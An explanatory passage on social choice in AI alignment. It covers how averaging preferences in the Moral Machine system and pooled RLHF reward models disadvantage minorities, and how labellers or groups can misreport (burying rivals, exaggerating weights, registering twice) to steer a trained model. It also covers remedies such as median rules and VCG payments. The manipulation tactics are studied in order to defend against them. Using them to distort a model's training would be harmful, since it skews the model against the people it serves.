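- **90 degrees apart.** The minority's vector is (0, 1). The average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). Its angle from the majority is arctan(0.3/0.7) = 23.2 degrees, so the minority wins 23.2/90 = 25.8 percent of disputes.
- **150 degrees apart.** The minority's vector is (−0.866, 0.5). The average is (0.7 − 0.260, 0.15) = (0.440, 0.15), and its angle is arctan(0.15/0.440) = 18.8 degrees. The minority wins 18.8/150 = 12.5 percent.

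The minority gets less than its 30 percent both times, even though everyone is honest. The average lies 30 percent of the way along the straight line from the tip of the majority's arrow to the tip of the minority's. Seen from the centre of the circle, a stretch near the end of that line covers a smaller angle than an equal stretch near the middle, so the first 30 percent of the line covers less than 30 percent of the angle. The effect grows as the arrows move apart. Disputes also become more common, rising from half of all cases at 90 degrees to five sixths at 150. The minority loses 37 percent of all cases at 90 degrees and 73 percent at 150.

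Now suppose someone cuts the minority's share of the sample from 30 to 15 percent. At 90 degrees the average becomes (0.85, 0.15), its angle is arctan(0.15/0.85) = 10.0 degrees, and the minority wins 10.0/90 = 11.1 percent of disputes. Halving its presence has cut its influence by 57 percent. The same calculation for other angles gives:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 15% minority |
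|---|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% | 14.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% | 11.1% |
| 150° | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| 170° | 4.3% | 1.2% |

Exclusion does the most damage to groups that disagree most with the majority. In a sample of 1,000 people, an organiser could cut a minority's share from 30 to 15 percent by deleting about 176 of its 300 members, or by recruiting another 1,000 people from the majority. On a website open to volunteers, a similar shift could happen without an organiser if news of the site spread mainly among one group.

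It is hard to say how far apart the groups in the Moral Machine data are. No demographic characteristic reversed any of the nine preferences, so arrows built from those preferences for men and women, or for young and old, must be less than 90 degrees apart. The upper rows of the table, where the loss from averaging is small, are therefore a better guide to such groups. The lower rows apply to people with opposed values, whom a demographic breakdown can miss.

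*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used the real data to fit a preference model to each country's respondents, then tested several ways of making a long series of decisions on cases where opinions diverged strongly. A single model trained on everyone's combined answers performed much like approval voting, which suggests a bias towards majority and plurality opinion. Pooling answers before fitting a model is not quite the same as averaging fitted vectors, so this supports Feffer and colleagues' finding only indirectly.

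### Strategic reports

In the second half of their analysis, Feffer and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone reports honestly and treat the two groups as players in a game. Each group reports a vector of length 1, which may or may not reflect its true preferences, and wants the average to point as close as possible to its true direction.

A 30 percent minority gains a little from misreporting if the majority stays honest. When the groups are 90 degrees apart, the minority does best by exaggerating its position to 115.4 degrees from the majority. This turns the average to 25.4 degrees from the majority and raises the minority's share of disputes won from 25.8 to 28.2 percent. No report can turn the average further, because a minority with share α can pull it at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)) from the majority's report, which is 25.4 degrees here.

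The majority has much more to gain. If the minority reports (0, 1) honestly, the majority can report (0.904, −0.429), which points 25.4 degrees to the other side of its true direction. The average is then

0.7 × (0.904, −0.429) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.632, 0),

which points exactly where the majority wants. The minority wins no disputes at all. The majority can do this whatever the minority reports, because the minority's sideways pull is at most α and the majority has 1 − α to set against it.

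In a pure Nash equilibrium, each group makes a definite report rather than picking one at random, and neither could do better by changing its own report alone. The pair of reports just described is a pure equilibrium, because the minority can pull the average at most 25.4 degrees from the majority's false report, and its honest report already pulls it that far. In any pure equilibrium, the average must match the majority's true vector and the majority wins every dispute, because otherwise the majority would change its report.

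A pure equilibrium does not always exist. Feffer and colleagues prove that there is one exactly when the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)).

For a 30 percent minority the limit is 154.6 degrees. Suppose the majority's true direction is 0 degrees and the minority's is 160. The minority pulls the average upwards, so the majority reports −25.4 degrees to bring it back to 0. The minority's true direction is now almost directly opposite the majority's report, and the minority does better to pull the other way round the circle. That takes the average to −50.8 degrees, which is 149.2 degrees from the minority's true direction instead of 160. The majority then has to correct in the opposite direction, the minority switches sides again, and the reports never settle.

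A majority could also turn an unpredictable contest into one it always wins by removing some of its opponents. At 160 degrees, cutting the minority from 30 to 25 percent raises the limit to 160.5 degrees, so a pure equilibrium exists, and in it the majority wins every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not conspire, because each does best by reporting what the group as a whole would want reported. But they do need a motive, and they need to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie, since the site was collecting data for research. They could misreport only by choosing outcomes they did not prefer. For example, someone who wanted cars to give more weight to children could have chosen the children in every scenario, even when they would really have saved a larger group of adults.

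The original system also lets participants gain influence in a way that the two-group model rules out, by answering more consistently. Noothigattu and colleagues average the fitted vectors without first scaling them to equal length, and more consistent answers produce a longer vector, which counts for more in the average. If one person chooses the younger group 69 percent of the time and another does so 84 percent of the time in the same kind of case, the second person's fitted weight is about twice the first's. As late as 2022, *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, which extends the method, left its resistance to manipulation for future research.

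### Medians and a random member

Replacing the mean with a median could make manipulation harder, but there is more than one way to define the median of lists of 23 weights. Feffer and colleagues discuss two. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors, and it is not strategyproof in general. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle report for each weight separately, is strategyproof, though a group acting together can sometimes gain by misreporting.

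In the two-group model, the coordinate-wise median is stable but gives the minority no influence. If 70 of 100 people report the same vector, their report is the median for every weight, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Cutting the minority from 30 to 15 percent therefore doesn't change the result. Raising a group's share from 49 to 51 percent, however, lets it decide every dispute.

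Random dictatorship, which draws one member at random and uses that member's vector, gives nobody a reason to lie. The minority's chance of deciding is exactly its share of the membership, 30 percent or 15 percent, at any angle. An organiser who halves that share also halves the minority's influence. This is slightly better for the minority than averaging, but it doesn't protect them from exclusion. Feffer and colleagues also report the usual objection, that a major social decision should not depend on one stranger's views. They do not think a better formula would be enough, and suggest also giving people with conflicting values a chance to debate those values.

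### The case for averaging

Noothigattu and colleagues used averaging for practical reasons. A car in an emergency has a fraction of a second to decide, which is too little time to run a million models. If the averaging is done in advance, the car only has to score the available outcomes. The vector also applies to cases nobody voted on, which matters because there are far more possible combinations of victims than any survey could ask about.

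The researchers also defend averaging on statistical grounds, because they expect it to cancel out much of the noise from participants who click carelessly or misunderstand a scenario. To check how much the averaging loses, they compared the averaged vector's choice with the result of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual participants' models. Across 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two outcomes to choose from and 95.1 percent with ten.

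Most of these advantages do not depend on taking the mean. A median vector or a randomly drawn participant's vector would be just as fast and cover just as many new cases. Reducing noise does require combining many people, since a single participant's vector, fitted to about 14 answers, would be a poor guide. In a simulation with ten features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the right group decision 84.3 percent of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4 percent. But averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. If the sample contains too few women or people from one country, adding more volunteers of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to what the whole population wants.

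The 98.2 percent figure doesn't resolve the objection about minorities either. It includes test cases on which nearly everyone agrees, and its benchmark favours majorities. With two outcomes, a Borda count is a majority vote, under which the minority in the two-group model would win no disputes. This comparison gives defenders of averaging a better argument. When everyone is honest, a 30 percent minority wins about a quarter of disputes at 90 degrees under averaging, which is less than its share but more than it would win by a majority vote on each case.

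Noothigattu and colleagues call their system a proof of concept and consider some of its limits fixable. They suggest summarising the population with a small number of different models instead of one average. This could preserve a minority's view as a separate model, though they leave open how to combine the models into a decision. They also point to a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, where the voters were a few dozen representatives of donors and recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. Choosing the voters this way avoids relying on whoever happens to visit an open website, but it gives more power to whoever draws up the list, because replacing three people in a group of 30 changes a tenth of the electorate.

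## Labellers who misreport when a language model is trained

The Moral Machine researchers fitted a separate preference vector to each participant before averaging. Developers who train a language model by RLHF usually pool all the labellers' comparisons instead and fit one reward model to the pool, which doesn't identify who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when labellers disagree, this procedure ranks outputs by the Borda count.

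### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Suppose five labellers each compare every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Of the 15 comparisons, A wins 8, B wins 7 and C wins none. These totals are also the answers' Borda points, because an answer wins two comparisons from each labeller who ranks it first and one from each who ranks it second.

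The fitted scores follow the same order. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding scores under which each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score is more likely to beat any given rival, so it has more expected wins. The answer that won more comparisons must therefore have the higher score. An answer that lost every comparison, like C, would get a score of minus infinity, so the proof adds a small penalty on extreme scores, which keeps them finite without changing the order.

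The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any output any score. Real developers have a limited number of comparisons, mostly between their own model's answers, and a neural network cannot score each answer independently of the others. A real reward model therefore only approximates the Borda count.

A Borda count records which answer each labeller prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. The low-income minority badly needs that information. Pooled comparisons favour the majority's mild preference, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

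The same paper shows the effect of pooling in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, labellers judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 3.7 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 52.4 percent for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1 percent for one trained on both. The researchers' method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, and a developer can then judge answers by the low end. The best version of the method cut the rate to 13.4 percent, with little loss in judging helpfulness. The method can reveal that labellers disagree, but it can't distinguish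 a false label from an honest disagreement.

### Burying a rival

The two labellers who prefer B can make it win by ranking the answers B, C, A instead of B, A, C. A then drops to 6 points, B keeps its 7 and C gets 2. Each of the two has lied only in ranking C above A, a tactic voting theorists call burying. Three of the five labellers still say they prefer A to B, but the fitted scores now put B ahead by 0.31, so the model predicts that only 42 percent of labellers prefer A. Fitting A's losses to C lowers A's score, which also lowers it relative to B.

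The liars need to know that A is their main rival and that C is not going to win. Burying becomes risky if the other side does it too. If A's three supporters respond by ranking the answers A, C, B, the count is 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, so C comes within a point of winning even though everyone honestly ranks it last.

B can also win without any labeller lying. Dropping two of A's three supporters leaves one labeller who ranks the answers A, B, C and two who rank them B, A, C, so B wins by 5 points to 4. A subtler way is to give B's supporters more questions. The Borda count adds up comparisons, so a labeller who answers twice as many questions has twice the weight. If B's two supporters go through all the pairs twice and A's three supporters do so once, B wins by 11 to 10.

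Whether burying helps a labeller depends on how the developer uses the scores. The example assumes that the trained model always gives the highest-scoring answer. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) instead consider a model that chooses between two answers at random, with the probabilities implied by the fitted scores. They count each labeller's welfare over all the pairs that come up in use. They show that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if these are the same pairs as in training and labellers always choose the answer they report as better.

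In the example with five labellers, B wins 7 of the 15 comparisons whether or not its supporters lie, so a model that reproduces those frequencies gives B equally often either way. The lie only moves two wins from A to C, which B's supporters like less than A. A deployed chatbot falls between the two cases, because training pushes it towards high-scoring answers but it still draws its answers partly at random.

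### One labeller against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studies developers who do keep track of who made each comparison. Each of *k* labellers compares *n* fixed pairs of answers. A labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features, with her own weights. An honest labeller chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that her true weights imply, while a dishonest one chooses as if she had different weights. Each labeller cares only about the average reward that the trained model's answers give her. The developer wants the model with the highest social welfare, which is the average of these rewards across all labellers.

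They first examine two existing methods for labellers with conflicting preferences. Pessimistic Social Welfare looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward and allows for errors in estimating the weights. With enough data, it simply maximises the total. Take two labellers and two possible answers, *a* with features (0.5, 0.5) and *b* with features (0.75, 0):

| | Reward from *a* | Reward from *b* |
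|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Honest total** | **1** | **0.75** |
| Labeller 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after the lie** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

If both labellers report honestly, the method chooses *a* and labeller 1 gets 0.5. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the method chooses *b* and she gets 0.75.

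The same lie works on MaxMin-RLHF, the other method, which maximises the reward of whichever labeller does worst. If labeller 2's weights are (0.5, 0.5), answer *a* gives both labellers 0.5, while *b* gives them 0.75 and 0.375 respectively, so the method chooses *a*. If labeller 1 falsely claims to get nothing from *a*, the method chooses *b* instead.

The first lie reduces the two labellers' total reward by a quarter. The second raises their total from 1 to 1.125, though labeller 2 ends up worse off. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one labeller destroys nearly all of the others' potential welfare. Suppose there are ten labellers, and the method accepts weights up to 9. Nine of them care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. The tenth cares only about a slant towards her political party. Nobody cares about bullet points. There are two possible answers. The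 first has an accuracy of almost 1. The second is inaccurate and full of bullet points, with a slant of 0.01. If everyone reports honestly, the totals are about 9 for the first answer and 0.01 for the second.

The tenth labeller now reports a weight of 9 on bullet points and zero on everything else. The example is constructed so that the second answer scores very slightly higher on bullet points than the first does on accuracy, so the second answer's reported total is slightly higher and the method chooses it. The true total falls from about 9 to 0.01, and a sufficiently faint slant would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

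She doesn't need to state a number to do this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller who gives accuracy a weight of 1 picks the more accurate of two answers 73 percent of the time if they differ by one unit. A weight of 9 on bullet points means picking the answer with more of them 99.99 percent of the time for the same difference. She can therefore imitate that weight by always choosing the answer with more bullet points, because perfect consistency looks like intense preference, as it does in the Moral Machine system.

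This worst case depends on the gap between the honest labellers' weights and the highest weight the method accepts. If the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same length, the lying labeller's report would count for about 1 against a total of 9 for the other nine labellers, and this lie would fail. But scaling would also discard real differences in how much people care.

### The cost of strategyproofness

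A developer might respond by insisting on a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every such method in some cases achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare, even with unlimited data.

The proof turns elections into training problems. Each option becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeller who gets a reward of 1 from her favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method therefore gives a strategyproof voting rule. If the method did better than the bound, at least three answers would have to be able to win, because when all the labellers agree, anything other than their first or second choice is worth almost nothing. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule would then be a dictatorship. But a dictatorship does badly when the dictator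 likes X best and Y second, while everyone else likes Y best and X least. It chooses X, for a total reward of about 1, when Y would have given almost *k*.

Choosing at random doesn't help. A later theorem of Gibbard's shows that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery between dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The shared second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a dictatorship picks somebody's favourite, which is worth about 1 in total. A rule restricted to two options could pick the shared second choice only if it was one of the two, which is unlikely when many answers could have been the shared second choice.

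The bound gets worse as labellers join, which is surprising because each member of a larger group normally has less to gain from lying. But the bound describes the worst case, and real preferences may seldom look like that. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested one strategyproof rule on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. In their own theory, the worst cases arise only when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly disagrees, a pattern they did not find in the four datasets.

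Another approach is to accept some misreporting but limit how much labellers can gain from it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls strict strategyproofness too restrictive for training on preferences and instead proposes a method that caps this gain. It treats labellers as groups, each of which wants the model to give that group's favourite answer as often as possible.

### A median of fitted preferences

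Kleine Buening and colleagues also settle for a limit on the gain, using the median rule. Other researchers have proposed paying labellers for honest answers or learning how much weight each one deserves, but this method needs neither. Its name, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, refers to maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that make a labeller's choices most probable. It has five steps:

1. Fit a list of weights to each labeller's own comparisons.
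2. Around each fitted list, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the labeller was using. The more comparisons she made, the smaller the region.
3. Pick one list of weights from each region and take the median of each feature's weights separately. Repeating this for every possible pick gives a set of medians.
4. Rate each way the trained model could behave by the lowest reward it would get under any median in the set. This is the pessimistic part.
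5. Choose the behaviour with the highest rating.

The guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the model can raise or lower the average level of each feature of its answers without affecting the others. For any list of weights, the best behaviour is then to raise each feature with a positive weight as far as possible and lower each feature with a negative weight as far as possible, so only the sign of each median matters.

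Suppose five labellers have weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on how cautious an answer is. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. Both are positive, so either rule makes the model more cautious. If the labeller at −2 reports −6 instead, the average falls to −0.2 and the model becomes less cautious. The median stays at 1 if she reports any negative number, and a positive number could only raise it. If the developer could see the reported weights directly and used their median, no labeller would have a reason to lie, as under the ordinary median rule.

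The developer sees only comparisons and has to estimate the weights, which makes the guarantee approximate. An estimation error could give a small weight the wrong sign, and a labeller might exaggerate to prevent that. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, labeller *i* can gain no more from misreporting than

*C* × κᵢ × √((*d* + log(*k*/δ)) / *n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *C* is a constant and κᵢ measures how well the labeller's comparisons cover everything the model might do. If she never sees two answers that differ in caution, the developer can't tell what she thinks of caution, and κᵢ is large. Her answers don't affect κᵢ, which depends only on the pairs she sees. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that exaggeration which keeps every sign the same does not worsen their guarantee for the group, and they extend the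 results from single answers to tasks with several steps.

The formula gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to, because *C* can be large. It includes a factor of 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where *R* is the size of the largest reward, positive or negative, that an answer can have. If *R* is 5, this factor is about 150. Even if κᵢ and everything else in *C* were 1, with ten features each labeller would have to make more than 225,000 comparisons to bring the limit below one unit of reward. Worst-case limits are often loose, so the real gain from lying could be much smaller than the limit.

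The method's shortfall from the best possible social welfare also has a limit, which has two parts. The first comes from using the median instead of the average and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of labellers. The second comes from estimation errors and grows in proportion to *k*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. With ten times as many labellers, each must make about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the method converges to the best policy if the developer can collect that much data.

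That conclusion also requires the median preference in the population to equal the average, as it does when opinions spread evenly on both sides of the middle but not when they are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, suppose 80 percent of students put a weight of −1 on reading about the grant and 20 percent put a weight of +10 on it. The average is +1.2, so mentioning the grant raises social welfare, but the median stays at −1 however many labellers the company recruits. Using the median prevents labellers from gaining influence by pretending to care intensely, but it also gives no extra weight to people who really do.

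The assumption that features can vary separately also excludes many real choices. A chatbot can't make an answer much shorter and much more detailed at once. The earlier examples of successful lies and the proof that strategyproofness makes results worse all used answers that came as fixed bundles of features. That theorem doesn't apply to the median method, because the method assumes that such bundles don't occur.

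### The dispute over majority conditions

Even with honest labellers, a reward model can go against what they want. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested Bradley–Terry fitting against two conditions, or axioms, from social choice theory:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every labeller prefers one answer to another, the reward model should score it higher.
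- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the reward model should produce that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies the first condition but not the second. Ge and colleagues proved that if the reward model has to be a weighted sum of features, Bradley–Terry fitting and a large family of similar methods can violate both.

A model fitted to comparisons can contradict one that everybody agrees on. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with a single labeller. To use illustrative numbers, suppose she weights two features at 0.5 and 1 and compares three answers with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). Her rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she prefers the third answer to the second. If the model's vector of weights must have length 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.06),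 which gives the third answer a score of −0.09 and puts it below the second. The first answer differs a lot from the other two on the first feature, so the model puts nearly all of its limited weight there to get those comparisons right with confidence.

With several labellers, disagreement has a similar effect even if nobody limits the weights, because any large difference in scores contradicts at least one labeller. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can still violate Pareto optimality. They restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums under idealised conditions, in which the comparisons differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount, but majority consistency can still fail under those conditions.

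As an alternative to the fitting procedure, Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another, an algorithm that violates the conditions less often than fitting a weighted sum by Bradley–Terry does.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails such basic conditions. Their explanation is that most comparisons in real datasets are labelled by only one person, so each pair of answers has a clear winner and the number of comparisons an answer wins equals the number of rivals it beats. They show that RLHF then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the top score to any answer that beats every other. If a pair has several labels, they suggest replacing them with the majority verdict before fitting. This amounts to the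 Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of rivals they beat. Their result doesn't contradict that of Ge and colleagues, because Xiao, Shi and colleagues let the reward model give any answer any score.

Comparing each pair of answers by majority vote would defeat the lie in the example with five labellers. Even when B's two supporters bury A by ranking it last, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A wins. But the Copeland rule is not strategyproof in general. Suppose that two labellers rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C and one ranks them C, A, B. If everyone reports honestly, A beats both rivals. If B's supporters bury A, then C beats A, A beats B and B beats C. This leaves a three-way tie, which B wins if the tie-break favours it.

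Taking only one label per pair creates a different problem, because the "majority" is then a majority of the collected labels, not of the labellers. If the developer asks one of the original five labellers at random to compare A and B, there is a 40 percent chance that the labeller prefers B, and the reward model will follow that one answer. Whoever assigns comparisons can raise that chance to 100 percent by choosing a labeller who prefers B. A labeller who lies about a pair also determines the result, because the pair has no other label.

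### Incentives, evidence and the pool of labellers

There is little evidence that paid labellers misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from a known property of the Borda count. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might promote narratives they favour, but their results are theorems, with no data on real labellers. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real choices, including those of 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, but assume these are sincere. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

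A typical labeller may have little reason to lie. She is paid for her work regardless of how the final model behaves, sees few of the other labellers' answers and contributes a small share of the data. The incentive to lie is stronger for someone with a political cause who answers many comparisons or coordinates with others.

A developer who wants a particular result can get it by choosing the labellers, even if none of them lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labellers are representative of the population the model should serve, and their guarantees don't cover how to find such a group. In the example about caution, dropping the labellers at 2 and 3 leaves weights of −2, −1 and 1, so the median falls from 1 to −1 and the model becomes less cautious.

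Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooled RLHF already gives people different weights through "who enters the labeling pool", and they leave open who should choose the labellers. The college chatbot's labellers were its customers. If most students in the country needed the Pell Grant but most customers did not, the company could use the median method, get honest answers from every customer and still train the chatbot to leave the grant out.

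## Payments, votes on each question and random dictatorship

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that strategyproof training can sacrifice nearly all of the achievable welfare, but their proof covers only methods without payments. If participants pay for their influence, a developer can maximise total welfare and still make honesty everyone's best choice. Other researchers seek honest reports without payments, either by tying a labeller's influence to the accuracy of earlier answers or by reducing each report to votes on separate questions. All of these proposals take the list of participants as given.

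### Charging each group for the losses it causes

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that fine-tunes (further trains) one existing language model for several groups. The groups might be hospitals in the same city that have similar values but different specialities, and for which separate models would cost too much. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model that scores possible answers on a fixed scale. The company looks for the model with the highest total reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

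Without payments, a group does better by lying. Suppose it values three possible answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the trained model gives the first answer more often and the third less often. Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of exaggeration helps the group whatever the other groups report, provided that the group sees some value in every answer but doesn't value them all equally, and that the trained model still gives each answer some of the time.

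Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a payment scheme from economics. The company charges each group for the loss it causes the others, calculated as what they would have got from a model trained without that group minus what they get from the actual model.

In a simple case with no penalty, the company can train only two models, X and Y. Group 1 values X at 5, group 2 values Y at 3, and group 3 values Y at 1. If everyone is honest, X wins by 5 to 4. Without group 1, the others would have had Y, which is worth 4 to them, so group 1 pays 4 and comes out 1 ahead. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing because removing either one would still leave X the winner.

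If group 3 claims that Y is worth 3 to it, Y wins by 6 to 5. Without group 3, X would have won and the other two groups would have got 5 between them. Y gives them 3, so group 3 pays the difference of 2 for a model worth only 1 to it.

The reasoning holds for any numbers. A group ends up with its own value for the chosen model, plus the other groups' reported value for it, minus what the others would have had without the group. Its report can't affect that last amount, so the group wants the company to choose the model with the highest sum of the group's true value and the others' reported values. The company does that when the group is honest. An honest group also never pays more than it gains.

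The argument assumes that a unit of payment hurts every group as much as a unit of reward helps it, so the company needs an exchange rate between reward and money. It also requires an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, which excludes MaxMin-RLHF. Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation, because the company has to train an extra model for each group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can compare against versions of the model saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but sometimes requires the company to pay the group.

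The researchers tested the scheme on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, which used summaries of Reddit posts, one group cared about faithfulness and the other about overall quality. A group could lie by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. Either lie produced a model that the group liked better, but it also raised the group's payment enough that honesty left the group best off every time.

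In a further simulation, three groups with 4, 5 and 3 members wanted helpful, harmless and funny answers respectively. The results depended on the size that the first group claimed:

| Claimed size | Value to group 1 | Payment | Value minus payment | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

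The groups in these tests were reward models with invented sizes, not people, and the theorem already implies that honesty is best when the company calculates the payments exactly. The results are more useful for showing how much a group can gain by lying when there are no payments. By tripling its claimed size, group 1 nearly quadruples its own value and reduces the total by 42 percent.

### One group under two names

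The guarantee also assumes that each group registers only once. Suppose group 3 registers as two groups, each claiming that Y is worth 6 to it. Y wins by 15 to 5. If one of the two were removed, Y would still win by 9 to 5, so neither changes the result and neither pays.

| | X | Y | Winner | Group 3 pays | Group 3's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 5 | 4 | X | 0 | 0 |
| Group 3 claims 3 | 5 | 6 | Y | 2 | −1 |
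| Group 3 registers twice and claims 6 each time | 5 | 15 | Y | 0 | +1 |

The true total has fallen from 5 to 4, and the company collects nothing. Any claim above 2 from each identity would have been enough. Two real groups can do the same by agreement. If groups 2 and 3 each claim 6, Y wins by 12 to 5 and would still win by 6 to 5 if either one were removed.

Economists know this weakness from auctions. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out that VCG payments make honesty optimal only if each bidder makes one bid under their own name. According to *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011), Yokoo and colleagues showed that bidders can profit by bidding under two names in any efficient auction for bundles of items. An auction can be false-name-proof if it gives up efficiency. However, *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, such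 an auction with *m* items can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best total value, which is a fifth for nine items.

A fixed registration fee can deter a group from registering twice without weakening its incentive to be honest, because the fee doesn't depend on what the group reports. In the example, any fee above 1 would make the second registration unprofitable, but an honest group 3, which gets nothing from X, would then lose money by taking part. Sun and colleagues show that this conflict is general for the usual training penalties. If honest groups must never lose by joining, there are cases in which the company can charge practically nothing beyond the VCG-type payment.

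Double registration is probably a small risk for hospitals that sign contracts, since the company can check who they are. But the company can still choose which hospitals to include. If it leaves out group 1, Y wins and nobody pays, because the payments cover only losses to registered groups. If it leaves out group 2, X still wins, but group 1 pays 1 instead of 4. Group 1 would therefore gain 3 from the exclusion of its main opponent.

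### Weights that depend on past accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024) avoid payments in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* because billing is complicated. Their method runs in rounds, for example one a week. In each round, every labeller sees the same pairs of answers and states the probability that the first answer in each pair is better. The system averages these reports using a weight for each labeller and trains the model on the result. It then observes which answer customers prefer.

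All labellers start with a weight of 1. After each round the system multiplies a labeller's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error),

where α sets the speed of adjustment. The error on a pair is the difference between the labeller's report and the outcome, which is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise.

When the error is squared, a labeller who wants a high weight does best by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes there is a 70 percent chance that customers will prefer the first answer. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 1, it is 0.3. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected squared error of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

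Hao and Duan conclude that the median rule, which is strategyproof for people with single-peaked preferences, fails for their labellers. The ordinary theory assumes that a labeller wants the result to be close to her own view, but in their model she wants the system to select her report, because selection gives her weight. Suppose everyone else reports 0.6 and she believes 0.2. An honest report can't be the median, so it gives her no weight, while a report of 0.6 has the same chance of selection as all the others. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to report 0.6, or any other single number. The earlier results on the median still hold, but they depend heavily on an assumption about what labellers want.

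The learned weights depend on such an assumption too. Labellers are assumed to care about their total weight over time, not about what the trained model does. A labeller with a political cause might report honestly until she has a high weight. Her reports in the last round no longer affect any weight she will use, so she could then answer 0 or 1 on every question that matters to her. The proof also concerns the labeller's own weight, while her influence depends on her share of all the labellers' weight. A labeller who maximised that share could sometimes gain slightly by distorting her reports.

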